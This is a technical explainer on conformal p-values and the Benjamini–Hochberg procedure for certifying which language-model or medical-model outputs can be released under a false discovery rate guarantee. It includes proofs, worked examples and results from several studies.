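Jin and Candès include this version as a variant, and Huang and colleagues use it for selective labelling. If the new answer is wrong, it and the *n*₀ wrong calibration answers are exchangeable, so its rank among them is equally likely to be anything from 1 to *n*₀ + 1. Therefore P(*p*₀ ≤ *t* | the answer is wrong) ≤ *t*. For this p-value, 0.03 does mean that at most 3% of wrong answers would look this convincing, averaged over calibration sets.

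The two formulas have the same numerator, so

*p* = *p*₀ × (*n*₀ + 1)/(*n* + 1).

*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) uses an example with 999 calibration answers, 199 of them wrong, as in the example above. The factor is then 200/1000, or 0.2.

| Wrong calibration answers scoring at least as high | *p* | *p*₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 49 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
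| 99 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| 199 | 0.200 | 1.000 |

A cut-off of 0.10 on *p* is the same as a cut-off of 0.50 on *p*₀. Half of all wrong answers pass it, and since a fifth of all answers are wrong, the joint error is 10%. The largest possible value of *p* is 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.2 would release every answer. That is reasonable for an operator who tolerates a joint error of 20%, because only about 20% of the answers are wrong.

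Huang and colleagues treat the factor (*n*₀ + 1)/(*n* + 1) as an estimate of the model's error rate. On this reading, *p*₀ measures only how unusual the score would be for a wrong answer, while *p* also reflects how rare wrong answers are. The two differ most when the calibration set contains no wrong answers. With 999 correct calibration answers, every new answer gets *p* = 0.001 because errors appear to be rare, but *p*₀ = 1 because there is no wrong answer to compare it with. The two are nearly the same for a model that is usually wrong. In the HIV data, where about 97% of the molecules are inactive, the factor is about 0.97. At a 10% target for the false discovery rate, Jin and Candès found 7.9% of the active molecules with the clipped score and 7.4% with *p*₀.

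*p*₀ has larger values than *p* but needs weaker assumptions about the data. It remains valid if the new questions are harder and the model gets more of them wrong, provided that the wrong answers still have the same distribution of scores. The joint guarantee for *p* also depends on the error rate, so it can fail then. If the error rate has not changed, an operator can get the same selections as with *p* by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to *p*₀ with a suitably higher target.

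## Choosing the cut-off with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) turns the p-values of a whole batch into one cut-off. The cut-off is strict when few new answers have small p-values and looser when many do. With *m* new answers and a target α, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and write *p*₍ₖ₎ for the *k*-th smallest.
2. Compare each *p*₍ₖ₎ with the limit α*k*/*m*.
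3. Find the largest *k* for which *p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ α*k*/*m*.
4. Release the *k* answers with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no *k* passes.

### A batch of ten answers

Suppose an operator has labelled 99 calibration answers and found 20 of them wrong. Ten new answers arrive, and the target false discovery rate is 10%. The table lists the new answers from highest to lowest confidence score. Each one's p-value is (1 + the number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high) / 100.

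| *k* | Wrong calibration answers scoring at least as high | *p* | BH limit | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.067 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.086 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 13 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.156 |
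| 10 | 18 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.190 |

The largest *k* that passes is 7, so BH releases the first seven answers. Releasing every answer with a p-value of 0.10 or less would also have included the eighth. The Bonferroni correction, which sets the limit at 0.1/10 = 0.01, would have released only the first two.

BH does not stop when a p-value near the top of the list exceeds its limit. Suppose the three wrong calibration answers that outscore the sixth new answer had also outscored the first. The first six p-values would then all be 0.04, and the first three would exceed their limits. But the seventh would still be 0.06, below its limit of 0.07, so BH would release the same seven answers.

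Whether BH releases an answer also depends on the other answers in the batch. Suppose the two best new answers had instead scored below all 20 wrong calibration answers, giving them p-values of 0.21. The answer with *p* = 0.06 would move up to fifth place, where the limit is 0.05. BH would then release only the four answers ahead of it, even though that answer's score and the calibration set had not changed.

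### The cut-off as an estimate of the false discovery rate

The last column of the table gives another way to read the procedure. A p-value of 0.06 is an estimate that 6% of all answers are wrong and score at least this high. In a batch of ten, that makes 0.6 wrong answers on average. Seven new answers score this high, so the estimated share of errors among them is 0.6/7, or 8.6%. At the eighth answer, the estimate is one wrong answer in eight, or 12.5%. Gui and colleagues write the estimate for any score cut-off as

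estimated FDR = *m*/(*n* + 1) × (1 + wrong calibration answers at or above the cut-off) / (new answers at or above the cut-off).

The condition *p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ α*k*/*m* is the same as *m* *p*₍ₖ₎/*k* ≤ α, where *m* *p*₍ₖ₎/*k* is an estimate of the FDR. BH therefore chooses the lowest score cut-off at which the estimated FDR is at most α. Jin and Candès take this form of BH from a 2004 paper by Storey and two colleagues and use it to work out how the method behaves in large batches.

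The number of new answers above the cut-off also reflects how often correct answers score this high, which a single p-value does not. The operator can count these answers without new labels.

The 8.6% is an estimate. The actual share of errors among the seven released answers must be a multiple of 1/7, and the operator doesn't know which one. BH also picks its cut-off after looking at the estimates, so it tends to pick one where the estimate happens to be low. A similar search over many cut-offs could easily let through too many errors, so we need a proof that BH does not.

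### What the proof has to show

The false discovery proportion in any batch is a sum with one term per new answer. Each released wrong answer contributes 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of released answers, and every other answer contributes 0. If each of the *m* new answers contributes at most α/*m* on average, the FDR is at most α.

This would be easy if *R* were a constant *r*. BH would then release an answer if its p-value was at most α*r*/*m*. Since each conformal p-value is valid on its own, the probability that an answer is wrong and passes this limit would be at most α*r*/*m*. Each such error would add 1/*r* to the false discovery proportion, so each answer's average contribution would be at most α/*m*. But *R* depends on the p-values, including that of the answer in question.

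We can write the BH cut-off for an answer so that it doesn't depend on that answer's own p-value. If BH releases an answer, lowering that answer's p-value leaves the released set unchanged, because the answer already passed. So we set the p-value of answer *j* to 0 and let *Rⱼ* be the number of answers that BH then releases. BH releases answer *j* exactly when its real p-value satisfies *pⱼ* ≤ α*Rⱼ*/*m*, and in that case *R* = *Rⱼ*. *Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) calls this the leave-one-out identity. For the eighth answer in the worked batch, *R*₈ = 8 and the cut-off is 0.08. Its real p-value is 0.10, so BH withholds it.

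Conformal p-values are dependent because they share a calibration set. If the two wrong calibration answers that score below all ten new answers had instead scored above them all, every p-value in the table would rise by 0.02, and BH would release six answers instead of seven. *Rⱼ* can therefore carry information about answer *j*, so we can't complete the proof by treating it as a constant, as we could if the p-values were independent.

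### Independent data

One way to deal with the shared calibration set is to show that it makes the p-values move in the same direction, a property called *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS). Showing this requires the calibration and new cases to be independent draws from one distribution.

Angelopoulos and colleagues define PRDS using *increasing sets*. A set of p-value lists is increasing if raising values in a list never takes the list out of the set. The p-values are PRDS on a subset of the hypotheses if, for every hypothesis *j* in that subset and every increasing set *A*, the probability that the whole list lies in *A*, given *pⱼ* = *x*, never falls as *x* rises.

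Raising p-values never leads BH to release more answers, so the lists of p-values for which it releases at most *k* answers form an increasing set. PRDS therefore implies that the probability of releasing at most *k* answers never falls as *pⱼ* rises. A small *pⱼ* thus tends to come with a large release, which limits the damage from an unlucky calibration set. If the calibration set gives a wrong answer a small p-value, it tends to give other answers small p-values too, and the error is then one among many released answers.

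Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values have this property in outlier detection, where the cases outside the null hypothesis can come from any distribution. Jin and Candès adapt the result by changing one p-value at a time. They replace answer *j*'s p-value with its oracle p-value *p*\*, computed from its true label, and leave the others unchanged. The other answers are then treated as possible outliers, so their true labels don't matter. This step requires independent data because the result of Bates and colleagues does.

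To complete the proof, let *tₖ* = α*k*/*m*, and let *R* now be the number of releases when answer *j* has the p-value *p*\*. If the answer is wrong, *p*\* equals the usual p-value for the clipped score, so nothing has changed. For other monotone scores, *p*\* can be smaller, but lowering the p-value of a released answer does not affect the release. The average contribution of answer *j* is therefore at most

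Σₖ (1/*k*) P(*R* = *k* and *p*\* ≤ *tₖ*),

where *k* runs from 1 to *m*. The new case has the same distribution as the calibration cases, so P(*p*\* ≤ *tₖ*) ≤ α*k*/*m*. Each term is then at most α/*m* times

P(*R* ≤ *k* | *p*\* ≤ *tₖ*) − P(*R* ≤ *k* − 1 | *p*\* ≤ *tₖ*).

By PRDS, replacing *tₖ* with the smaller *tₖ*₋₁ in the second probability can only reduce that probability, so the difference can only grow. The second probability in each term then cancels the first in the term before it, leaving only P(*R* ≤ *m* | *p*\* ≤ *tₘ*), which is 1. The contribution is therefore at most α/*m*, and the *m* contributions add up to at most α.

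### Exchangeable data

When an operator labels a random sample from a fixed collection of questions and applies the method to the rest, the cases are not independent, but they are still exchangeable. Jin and Candès have a second proof for such data that uses a symmetry argument instead of PRDS, and Gui and colleagues rely on this proof for language models.

We pool one new answer, *j*, with the *n* calibration answers. For every other new answer, we compute a modified p-value by counting the wrong answers in the pool that score at least as high as that answer, then dividing by *n* + 1. The usual formula always adds one to the count of wrong calibration answers, but the modified version does so only if *j* is wrong and scores at least as high. The operator cannot compute the modified p-value without knowing the label of *j*, but the proof requires only that it exist.

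Now suppose that *j* is wrong and that BH releases it. We can replace the other p-values with the modified ones without changing the release:

- If a new answer scores no higher than *j*, then *j* counts against it, just as the added one did. Its p-value stays the same.
- If a new answer scores higher than *j*, its modified p-value is lower by 1/(*n* + 1). But its original p-value was no larger than that of *j*, so BH had already released it, and lowering the p-value has no effect.

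We can also set the p-value of *j* to 0, as before. The number of releases is still *R*, but we can now calculate it without using the order of the pool. It depends only on which *n* + 1 answers are in the pool, with their labels and scores, and on the scores of the other new answers. Once we know these, the number is a constant *r*.

This is the step that needs exchangeability, which means that, given the pool and the other new answers, each of the *n* + 1 members must be equally likely to be the new one. So, as in the card game, the chance that the new answer is wrong and has a p-value of at most α*r*/*m* is at most α*r*/*m*. Each such error contributes 1/*r*, so the average contribution is at most α/*m*, and the sum is again at most α.

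Suppose the seventh answer in the worked batch is wrong. The pool then contains 100 answers, 21 of them wrong. The modified p-values of the six answers above it are 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03, and the three below it keep 0.10, 0.14 and 0.19. With the seventh p-value set to 0, BH still releases seven answers, so the p-value limit is 0.07. The new answer is equally likely to be any of the 100, so it has a 7% chance of being one of the seven highest-scoring wrong answers. If it is, it adds 1/7 to the proportion of released answers that are wrong, which makes its average contribution 0.01. Each of the ten new answers contributes at most 0.01 on average, so the FDR is at most 0.10.

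Both proofs require the operator to fix the score before using the calibration set. A score trained on the calibration answers would fit them better than new ones, so the members of the pool would no longer be interchangeable. For the exchangeable case, Jin and Candès also assume that no two scores are equal. This assumption is unnecessary in the argument above, because every tie counts against the new answer.

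### Why the form of dependence matters

BH can exceed its target if the p-values depend on one another in other ways. In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that running BH at the stricter level α/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) keeps the false discovery rate within the target under any dependence. For ten answers, the sum is 2.93, so a 10% target becomes 3.4%. In the worked batch, the stricter version would release no answers. The proofs above let the operator use ordinary BH and avoid this large loss of power.

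Their assumptions are easy to violate. When new questions differ from the calibration questions in a known way, an operator can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Jin and Candès found that BH with these weighted p-values kept the FDR within the target in all their experiments, but they could not prove that it always would. Lim proved that the FDR can exceed the target. In one counterexample with 80 calibration cases, eight new cases and a 10% target, the FDR is 11.4%.

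The reason is that a heavily weighted wrong answer in the calibration set can raise some weighted p-values and lower others. It raises the p-values of new answers that score below it, but it also adds to the total weight in the denominator, which lowers the p-values of new answers that score above it. The unweighted formula doesn't have this second effect because its denominator is always *n* + 1. Lim's counterexample is extreme, since its largest weight is 137 times the smallest. The possible excess shrinks as the calibration set grows relative to the weights.

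### Running BH on the wrong answers only

*Conformal Labeling*, by Huang and colleagues, looks different but makes the same selections. It starts from *p*₀, the p-value based only on the *n*₀ wrong calibration answers. Plain BH on these p-values keeps the FDR to at most α times the share of wrong answers in the batch. If 20% of the answers are wrong and the target is 10%, the FDR is at most 2%, so plain BH withholds many answers that it could have released within the target.

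Huang and colleagues correct for this by dividing α by (*n*₀ + 1)/(*n* + 1), their estimate of the error rate. They run BH on *p*₀ at the level

α′ = α(*n* + 1)/(*n*₀ + 1).

Since *p* = *p*₀(*n*₀ + 1)/(*n* + 1), multiplying both sides of *p*₀₍ₖ₎ ≤ α′*k*/*m* by (*n*₀ + 1)/(*n* + 1) gives *p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ α*k*/*m*. The two inequalities therefore hold for the same values of *k*.

In the worked batch, *n*₀ is 20, so the ten values of *p*₀ are 0.048, 0.048, 0.095, 0.143, 0.190, 0.190, 0.286, 0.476, 0.667 and 0.905. The uncorrected limits run from 0.01 to 0.10, and every value exceeds its limit, so BH releases nothing. The correction raises the level from 0.10 to 0.1 × 100/21 = 0.476. The seventh limit becomes 0.333, above the seventh value of 0.286, and the eighth becomes 0.381, below the eighth value of 0.476. BH releases the same seven answers as before. On real data, Huang and colleagues report a power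 of 88% with the correction and 19% without it, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

The two versions agree only if they handle ties in the same way. Gui and colleagues count ties against the new answer, while Huang and colleagues break them at random, as Jin and Candès do. Random tie-breaking also shrinks the 1 added to the count, so the p-values are slightly smaller and more answers can occasionally be selected. It doesn't change the selection in the worked batch, where the eighth answer's *p* would be between 0.09 and 0.10, still above its limit of 0.08.

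The corrected version also gives a short proof of FDR control for independent data. Let π be the model's error rate and *m*₀ the number of wrong answers in the new batch. Once we know which answers are wrong, α′ is a constant, and the guarantee for plain BH limits the FDR to

α × (*n* + 1)/(*n*₀ + 1) × *m*₀/*m*.

Choi proves that this step also holds with tied scores, provided that ties count against the new answer. Averaging over the labels replaces *m*₀/*m* with π. The average of (*n* + 1)/(*n*₀ + 1) is [1 − (1 − π)^(*n* + 1)]/π, because *n*₀ follows a binomial distribution. Multiplying these together gives

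FDR ≤ α[1 − (1 − π)^(*n* + 1)] ≤ α.

With an error rate of 20% and 99 calibration answers, the bracketed term is less than a billionth below 1. The added 1s are needed because a calibration set with no errors would otherwise make the estimated error rate zero and the corrected level infinite.

The proof assumes π is the same in the calibration set and the new batch. If wrong answers are more common in the new batch, the corrected level is too high and the FDR can exceed α.

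### When the method releases everything

A new answer's p-value is at most (*n*₀ + 1)/(*n* + 1), which it reaches when every wrong calibration answer scores at least as high. The last BH limit, at *k* = *m*, is α. If (*n*₀ + 1)/(*n* + 1) is at most α, every p-value meets this limit and BH releases the whole batch, whatever the scores. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% target, this happens whenever nine or fewer of the calibration answers are wrong.

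When the procedure releases every answer, that is usually the right decision. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and the operator accepts 10% errors, releasing everything meets the target, and withholding answers would only reduce the number of correct ones released. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got only 0.6% of a set of coding problems wrong, and their method released every answer at a 5% target.

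The model's error rate has to be comfortably below α for the method to reliably release every answer, because *n*₀ varies by chance. With 99 independent calibration answers and a 10% target, a model with a 5% error rate makes nine or fewer errors in 97% of calibration sets, while a model with a 9% error rate does so in 60%. In the other 40%, the method may withhold some answers even though releasing them all would have met the target.

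A calibration set can also contain unusually few errors by chance. A model with a 12% error rate makes nine errors or fewer in about 24% of calibration sets. With those sets, the method releases every answer, and 12% of the released answers are wrong on average. The FDR over all calibration sets still stays within 10%, because the method is more selective with the other sets.

An operator who wants the released answers to be more reliable than the model's answers in general therefore has to set α below the model's error rate. If α is above that rate, the confidence score may have no effect on which answers are released.

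## Conformal Alignment on question answering and radiology reports

The p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure work with any confidence score. Gui and colleagues train a small model to produce the score, and they call the whole pipeline Conformal Alignment. They call an output "aligned" if it has a property the user specifies, so here an answer is aligned if it passes the correctness rule. In AI research, "alignment" usually means making a model act in line with human values or intentions, but this method doesn't change the language model or its values.

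### From reference answers to a decision

The operator starts with a *reference set* of prompts that have trusted answers, such as reports by human experts, and takes five steps:

1. Generate the model's answer to each prompt and label it correct or wrong with the correctness rule.
2. Split the labelled answers at random into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Train a small predictor on the training set to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, using signals such as the agreement between repeated answers.
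4. Use this estimate as the confidence score for every calibration answer and every new answer.
5. Compute the p-values from the calibration set and apply BH to the new batch.

The split keeps the score independent of the calibration answers, as the proofs require, but it leaves fewer labels for calibration. In their main tests, Gui and colleagues used 20% of the reference set to tune the signals, 50% to train the predictor and 30% for calibration. At those proportions, a reference set of 2,000 answers leaves 600 for calibration.

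The predictor can be simple. Most of the reported results use logistic regression, which adds up the signals with fitted weights and converts the sum into a probability. Random forests and XGBoost, which are more flexible, led to similar conclusions.

### Trivia and reading comprehension

Gui and colleagues tested the pipeline on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and 7,700 from CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The CoQA prompts included the passage, but the TriviaQA prompts had no supporting text, so the model had to answer from memory. Two of Meta's models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, answered the questions without any further training. An answer again counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.3, a rule whose weaknesses are covered in a later section. The results are averages over 500 runs, each with a batch of 500 new questions, at target false discovery rates from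 5% to 95%.

On TriviaQA, the false discovery rate (FDR) closely followed the target until the method released every answer. It then levelled off at the model's error rate, which was about 50% for OPT-13B and no more than 25% for LLaMA-2-13B-chat.

The two models differed much more in power, the expected share of correct answers that the method releases. At a 5% target, power reached about 0.50 for LLaMA-2-13B-chat but was close to zero for OPT-13B. If 375 of LLaMA-2's 500 answers are correct, then at a power of 0.50 the method would release about 190 correct answers and about 10 wrong ones. The operator would have to check the other 300 by hand, even though more than half of them are also correct. With OPT-13B, the operator would have to check almost the whole batch.

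Gui and colleagues suggest using these power curves to compare language models. A curve shows how much of a model's output is usable at a given error level, which accuracy alone does not. But the curve depends on both the model and the confidence score, so a model could rank low because the predictor's input signals were poor.

### The model's own probability as a cut-off

The tests also included the shortcut from the first section, which treats the model's own probability of being right as accurate. The prompt showed the question, some candidate answers and the answer under review, then offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The model's self-rating was the probability it gave to option A. With a target of 5%, the shortcut released every answer with a self-rating of at least 0.95.

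The shortcut's FDR was above the target, and on CoQA this was true at every target tested. The shortcut also released a smaller share of the correct answers than Conformal Alignment did, despite letting through more errors. A stricter cut-off to reduce the errors would have lost still more correct answers.

This comparison changes two things, because Conformal Alignment uses labelled answers to set the cut-off and also uses signals other than the self-rating. Gui and colleagues separated the two effects by training the predictor on one signal at a time. When the predictor had only the self-rating, the FDR stayed within the target. For OPT-13B, however, the method released almost nothing at low targets, so both the FDR and the power were close to zero. The labels were therefore enough to control the FDR, but the method needed better signals to release a useful number of answers.

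LLaMA-2-13B-chat appeared more overconfident than OPT-13B, although it answered correctly more often. Gui and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models may tend to be more overconfident, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Which signals helped

The most useful signals came from having the model answer each question 20 times, with some randomness. The first answer was the one to release or withhold, and the others served only to measure agreement. Answers tend to agree more when the model has learned the correct one.

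Gui and colleagues measured agreement in several ways. Some signals used Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Others used DeBERTa, a separate language model, to judge whether one answer implied or contradicted another. On TriviaQA, the word-overlap signals gave the highest power. The self-rating and the number of different meanings in the 20 answers were among the weakest signals.

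Counting shared words worked better than comparing meanings, perhaps partly because the correctness rule for these questions also rewards shared wording. That can't be the only reason, since word overlap also came out ahead in the radiology test, where the rule compares medical findings.

Word overlap also has the practical advantage of requiring only the text of the answers, so an operator can compute it for a company's model even if the interface doesn't provide token probabilities. Generating the answers takes the most computation, since the operator has to produce 20 for every new question and every reference question.

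### How many labelled answers were enough

Gui and colleagues tested reference sets of 100, 500 and 2,000 answers. Larger sets gave slightly higher power, mostly at low targets, and both the error and the power varied less from run to run. They conclude that a few hundred labelled answers are enough for fairly high power. With the 20/50/30 split, a reference set of 500 leaves 150 answers for calibration, and a set of 100 leaves only 30. With 30 calibration answers, no p-value can be below 1/31, or about 0.03, so results at a 5% target depend heavily on chance.

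How the operator divided the reference set mattered less. Training the predictor on only 10% of it, or as much as 70%, slightly reduced power or made the results less stable. Gui and colleagues recommend using 30% to 50% of the set to train the predictor and about 20% to tune the signals.

### Chest X-ray reports

In the second application, the prompt is a chest X-ray and the answer is a written report. A hospital could send the released reports to doctors and have a radiologist read the remaining images. The data came from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with reports by radiologists.

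Gui and colleagues built their own report generator by joining a Vision Transformer, which is an image model, to the language model GPT-2. They trained the combination on 43,300 examples, which took about ten hours on a single graphics processor. It generated ten reports per image, again to measure agreement. The model could not supply a self-rating, so the predictor used only the other signals.

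To decide whether a generated report was correct, they ran it and the radiologist's report through CheXbert, a program that extracts 14 standard labels from a report's text. They reduced each label to "positive" or "not positive" and counted the generated report as correct if at least 12 of the 14 matched. A report can therefore get two labels wrong and still count as correct. Bai and Jin suggest a graded measure instead, such as the number of key findings on which the two reports differ.

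In one run, the cut-off score for releasing a report was 0.592. The method withheld a generated report that the predictor scored at 0.194. That report described a substantially enlarged heart and "little overall change" since an earlier scan, but the radiologist had found a heart of normal size and a substantial increase in cloudy areas in both lungs. The method released another generated report, which scored 0.875. Like the radiologist's report, it described clear lungs and a normal heart, but it left out the mild wear in the spine that the radiologist had noted.

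Again, the FDR stayed close to the target and 500 reference reports were enough for useful results. Power was lower than in the question-answering tests. Gui and colleagues attribute this to the harder task and the limited data for training the generator, and they expect results to improve with better models.

### Tests on newer language models

The models in these experiments are old (GPT-2 is from 2019, OPT-13B from 2022 and LLaMA-2 from 2023). The FDR guarantee does not depend on the model, but power does, so a result such as a power of 0.50 at a 5% FDR target is a poor guide to what an operator would get today. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025), which adapts the method to questions that arrive one after another, repeats the TriviaQA and CoQA tests, still with LLaMA-2-13B-chat.

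The most informative newer results are in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of their work on selective labelling. They skip the training step and take a confidence score directly from the model, so all the labelled answers can go into the calibration set. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the model's probability for its chosen option. For mathematics and programming, it reflects the token probabilities in the least certain parts of the output. The table shows some of their results, averaged over 1,000 runs. MedMCQA consists of medical multiple-choice questions, MATH-500 of mathematics problems and HumanEval+ of programming tasks.

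| Test | Model | Target | Model's error rate | FDR | Power | Share released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 40.4% | 9.9% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| MedMCQA | Qwen3-32B | 10% | 33.4% | 9.9% | 51.7% | 38.3% |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 10% | 28.9% | 9.9% | 70.0% | 55.2% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 5% | 6.6% | 4.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 47.8% | 47.6% |
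| HumanEval+ | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 5% | 7.3% | 4.8% | 75.5% | 73.9% |

On the medical questions, the more accurate models also had higher power, as in the comparison of OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. The mathematics results show that accuracy alone does not determine power. The Qwen and DeepSeek models had almost the same error rate on MATH-500, but the method released 93% of the answers from one and 48% from the other.

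The DeepSeek figures also show that the FDR can be within the target even when the score is weak. The method released 47.6% of all answers and 47.8% of the correct ones, hardly better than a random draw. These figures imply a selective risk of roughly 5.7%, not much below the model's overall error rate of 6.2%. The FDR was lower, at 4.8%, probably because the method released nearly everything in some runs and little or nothing in others, and runs that release nothing lower the FDR. An operator who looked only at the FDR might think that the released answers were clearly more reliable than the rest.

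A better score may solve this problem. On the mathematics tests, Huang and colleagues got higher power from a score measuring agreement between repeated answers than from token probabilities. Similarly, Gui and colleagues found that agreement was more informative than a model's rating of its own answer.

Their results also support the advice on sample size. When they tested Qwen3-32B on MedMCQA, the error and power varied much less from run to run with 500 calibration answers than with 100, and increasing the number to 1,000 made little further difference.

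Huang and colleagues tested only open language models from 2024 and 2025, with at most 70 billion parameters. No one appears to have published a test of FDR and power on the current leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those models would make fewer errors on questions like those in TriviaQA, so the method might release every answer at many FDR targets. On tasks that are still hard for them, power would depend on how well the available signals separate right answers from wrong ones, which can't be determined from the existing tests.

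### Medical foundation models

The most developed later application is in medicine. *Act or Defer*, Zitnik Lab's 2026 summary of work by Ying Jin, Intae Moon and Marinka Zitnik, describes StratCP, a method for medical foundation models, which are large pre-trained models that hospitals can adapt to many tasks. The tests used RETFound, which analyses images of the retina, and UNI, which analyses stained tissue slides. Both are image models, so the "answer" is a diagnosis or prognosis rather than text.

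StratCP can run the selection separately for each possible prediction, such as a particular tumour type. For each one, it computes conformal p-values and selects patients at a 5% FDR target, so that doctors can act on their predictions at once. It defers the other patients.

Gui and colleagues leave withheld cases to human experts, but StratCP also gives the doctor a list of possible diagnoses for each deferred patient. An ordinary prediction set would not be reliable for these patients, because they are harder to diagnose than average. StratCP applies the same selection rule to the calibration patients and keeps only those it would have deferred. It builds the lists from this group, so that the true diagnosis is on the list for, say, 95% of deferred patients. An optional step uses clinical guidelines to put related conditions on the same list, such as neighbouring stages of an eye disease.

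The main comparison was with standard conformal prediction, which treats a prediction as confident if the 95% prediction set contains a single diagnosis. On a test with 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected an average of 119.2 patients with an FDR of 4.8%, and the standard method selected 97.5 with an FDR of 4.0%. The standard method met the 5% limit but selected fewer patients than it could have. When predicting mutations in the IDH gene, which help to classify brain tumours, the standard method had an FDR of 9.6%, almost twice the limit, while StratCP had 4.6%. As with the HIV molecules, 95% coverage did not determine the error rate among the selected cases.

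A third test predicted which patients with diffuse glioma, a type of brain tumour, would survive at least 18 months. The goal was for 95% of the selected patients to survive that long. Among those selected by StratCP, 95.4% did, compared with only 77.7% when patients were selected using just the model's most likely outcome.

In brain-tumour diagnosis, acting on a routine tissue slide can spare a patient further molecular tests. In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate that this would save about 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case for one common tumour type. Their estimate for the United States is 66,000 laboratory days and $12.5 million a year, which implies roughly 7,600 cases. These figures are projections, and they list prospective trials as future work. A conference version, also called *Act or Defer*, presents StratCP for foundation models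 of electronic health records.

Other medical uses differ mainly in what counts as an error. *SafeImpute* treats a filled-in value in a patient's record as wrong if it differs from the true value by at least a set clinical tolerance. *SAFER* (2025) screens treatment recommendations. Its null hypothesis is that a recommendation's uncertainty is at or above a threshold, so a false discovery is a selected recommendation that is too uncertain, whether or not it would harm the patient.

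### When the method accepts nothing

An application to tax records shows that the method can be unhelpful even with plenty of data. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) wanted to know how much private grant money to US universities was for research. Three language models and a rule-based classifier labelled 121,070 short descriptions of the grants' purposes, and three people read a sample of 651. Conformal selection was one of the methods for deciding which machine labels to accept without further checking.

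When Koomullil limited the share of accepted descriptions with wrong labels, the method accepted none. The sample favoured descriptions attached to large sums of money because the aim was to estimate a total in dollars. The few sampled descriptions attached to small sums therefore represented a very large number of others, which probably kept the weighted p-values too high for the method to accept any.

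Koomullil then measured errors in dollars instead of descriptions. This suited both the sample and the purpose, since the single description "Education" covered 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion. Using this measure and a 5% error target, a related rule that sets a confidence threshold accepted labels covering 80% of the dollars outside the sample. In tests on held-out descriptions, 0.6% of the accepted dollars had wrong labels. Koomullil does not claim a guarantee for this rule, because its error bound assumes equally weighted, independent draws.

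## What determines how many correct answers are released

The false discovery rate (FDR) guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a random one, but with a poor score the method has low power, meaning it withholds most of the correct answers. Power can also be low because the model is often wrong or because the calibration set is too small. An operator needs to know the cause, since a better score won't help much if there are too few calibration labels.

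### Overlapping scores

Jin and Candès derive the power for the limit in which the calibration set and the batch both grow, and Gui and colleagues restate the result for language models. If the cases are independent and α is below the model's error rate, the cut-off converges to the lowest score *s* at which

P(wrong and score ≥ *s*) / P(score ≥ *s*) ≤ α.

The left side is the share of answers scoring at least *s* that are wrong. Power converges to P(score ≥ *s* | correct), the share of correct answers that score at least *s*.

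The method raises the score cut-off until wrong answers make up only a share α of the answers that remain. Raising the cut-off also removes few correct answers if the score distributions of correct and wrong answers barely overlap, but most of them if the overlap is heavy.

Suppose both curves are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the curve for correct answers lies 1 or 2 units higher. A random correct answer then outscores a random wrong one 76% of the time with a 1-unit gap and 92% of the time with a 2-unit gap. The table gives the large-sample results at a 5% target.

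| Model's error rate | Correct answer outscores wrong one | Power | Correct answers released per 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 30% | 119 |
| 20% | 92% | 86% | 345 |
| 50% | 76% | 1.7% | 4 |
| 50% | 92% | 54% | 134 |

The number of correct answers released depends heavily on the model's error rate. Raising the error rate from 20% to 50% reduces the number of correct answers from 400 to 250, but the number released with the weaker score falls from 119 to 4. At 50%, there are as many wrong answers as correct ones, so the cut-off has to rise to a score that few correct answers reach. This fits the earlier TriviaQA results, where the method released almost nothing from OPT-13B at a 5% target.

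A better score can make up for much of this. In the example, the method releases slightly more correct answers from the 50% model with the stronger score than from the 20% model with the weaker one.

### The best ranking

Jin and Candès also ask which score gives the most power in large samples. For each answer, let *q* be the probability that it is correct, given all available signals. The aim is to release as many correct answers as possible while keeping the sum of (1 − *q* − α) over the released answers at or below zero on average.

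At a 10% false discovery rate target, releasing an answer with *q* = 0.98 adds 0.02 expected errors and raises the number of errors allowed by 0.10, which leaves 0.08 to spare. That is enough to release one answer with *q* = 0.82, which exceeds its own allowance by 0.08. An answer with *q* = 0.74 would need twice as much. Answers with a higher *q* add more expected correct releases and use less of the spare allowance, so the best rule releases answers in order of *q*, highest first, until the allowance runs out. The last answers released can therefore be well below 90% likely to be correct, even with a 10% target.

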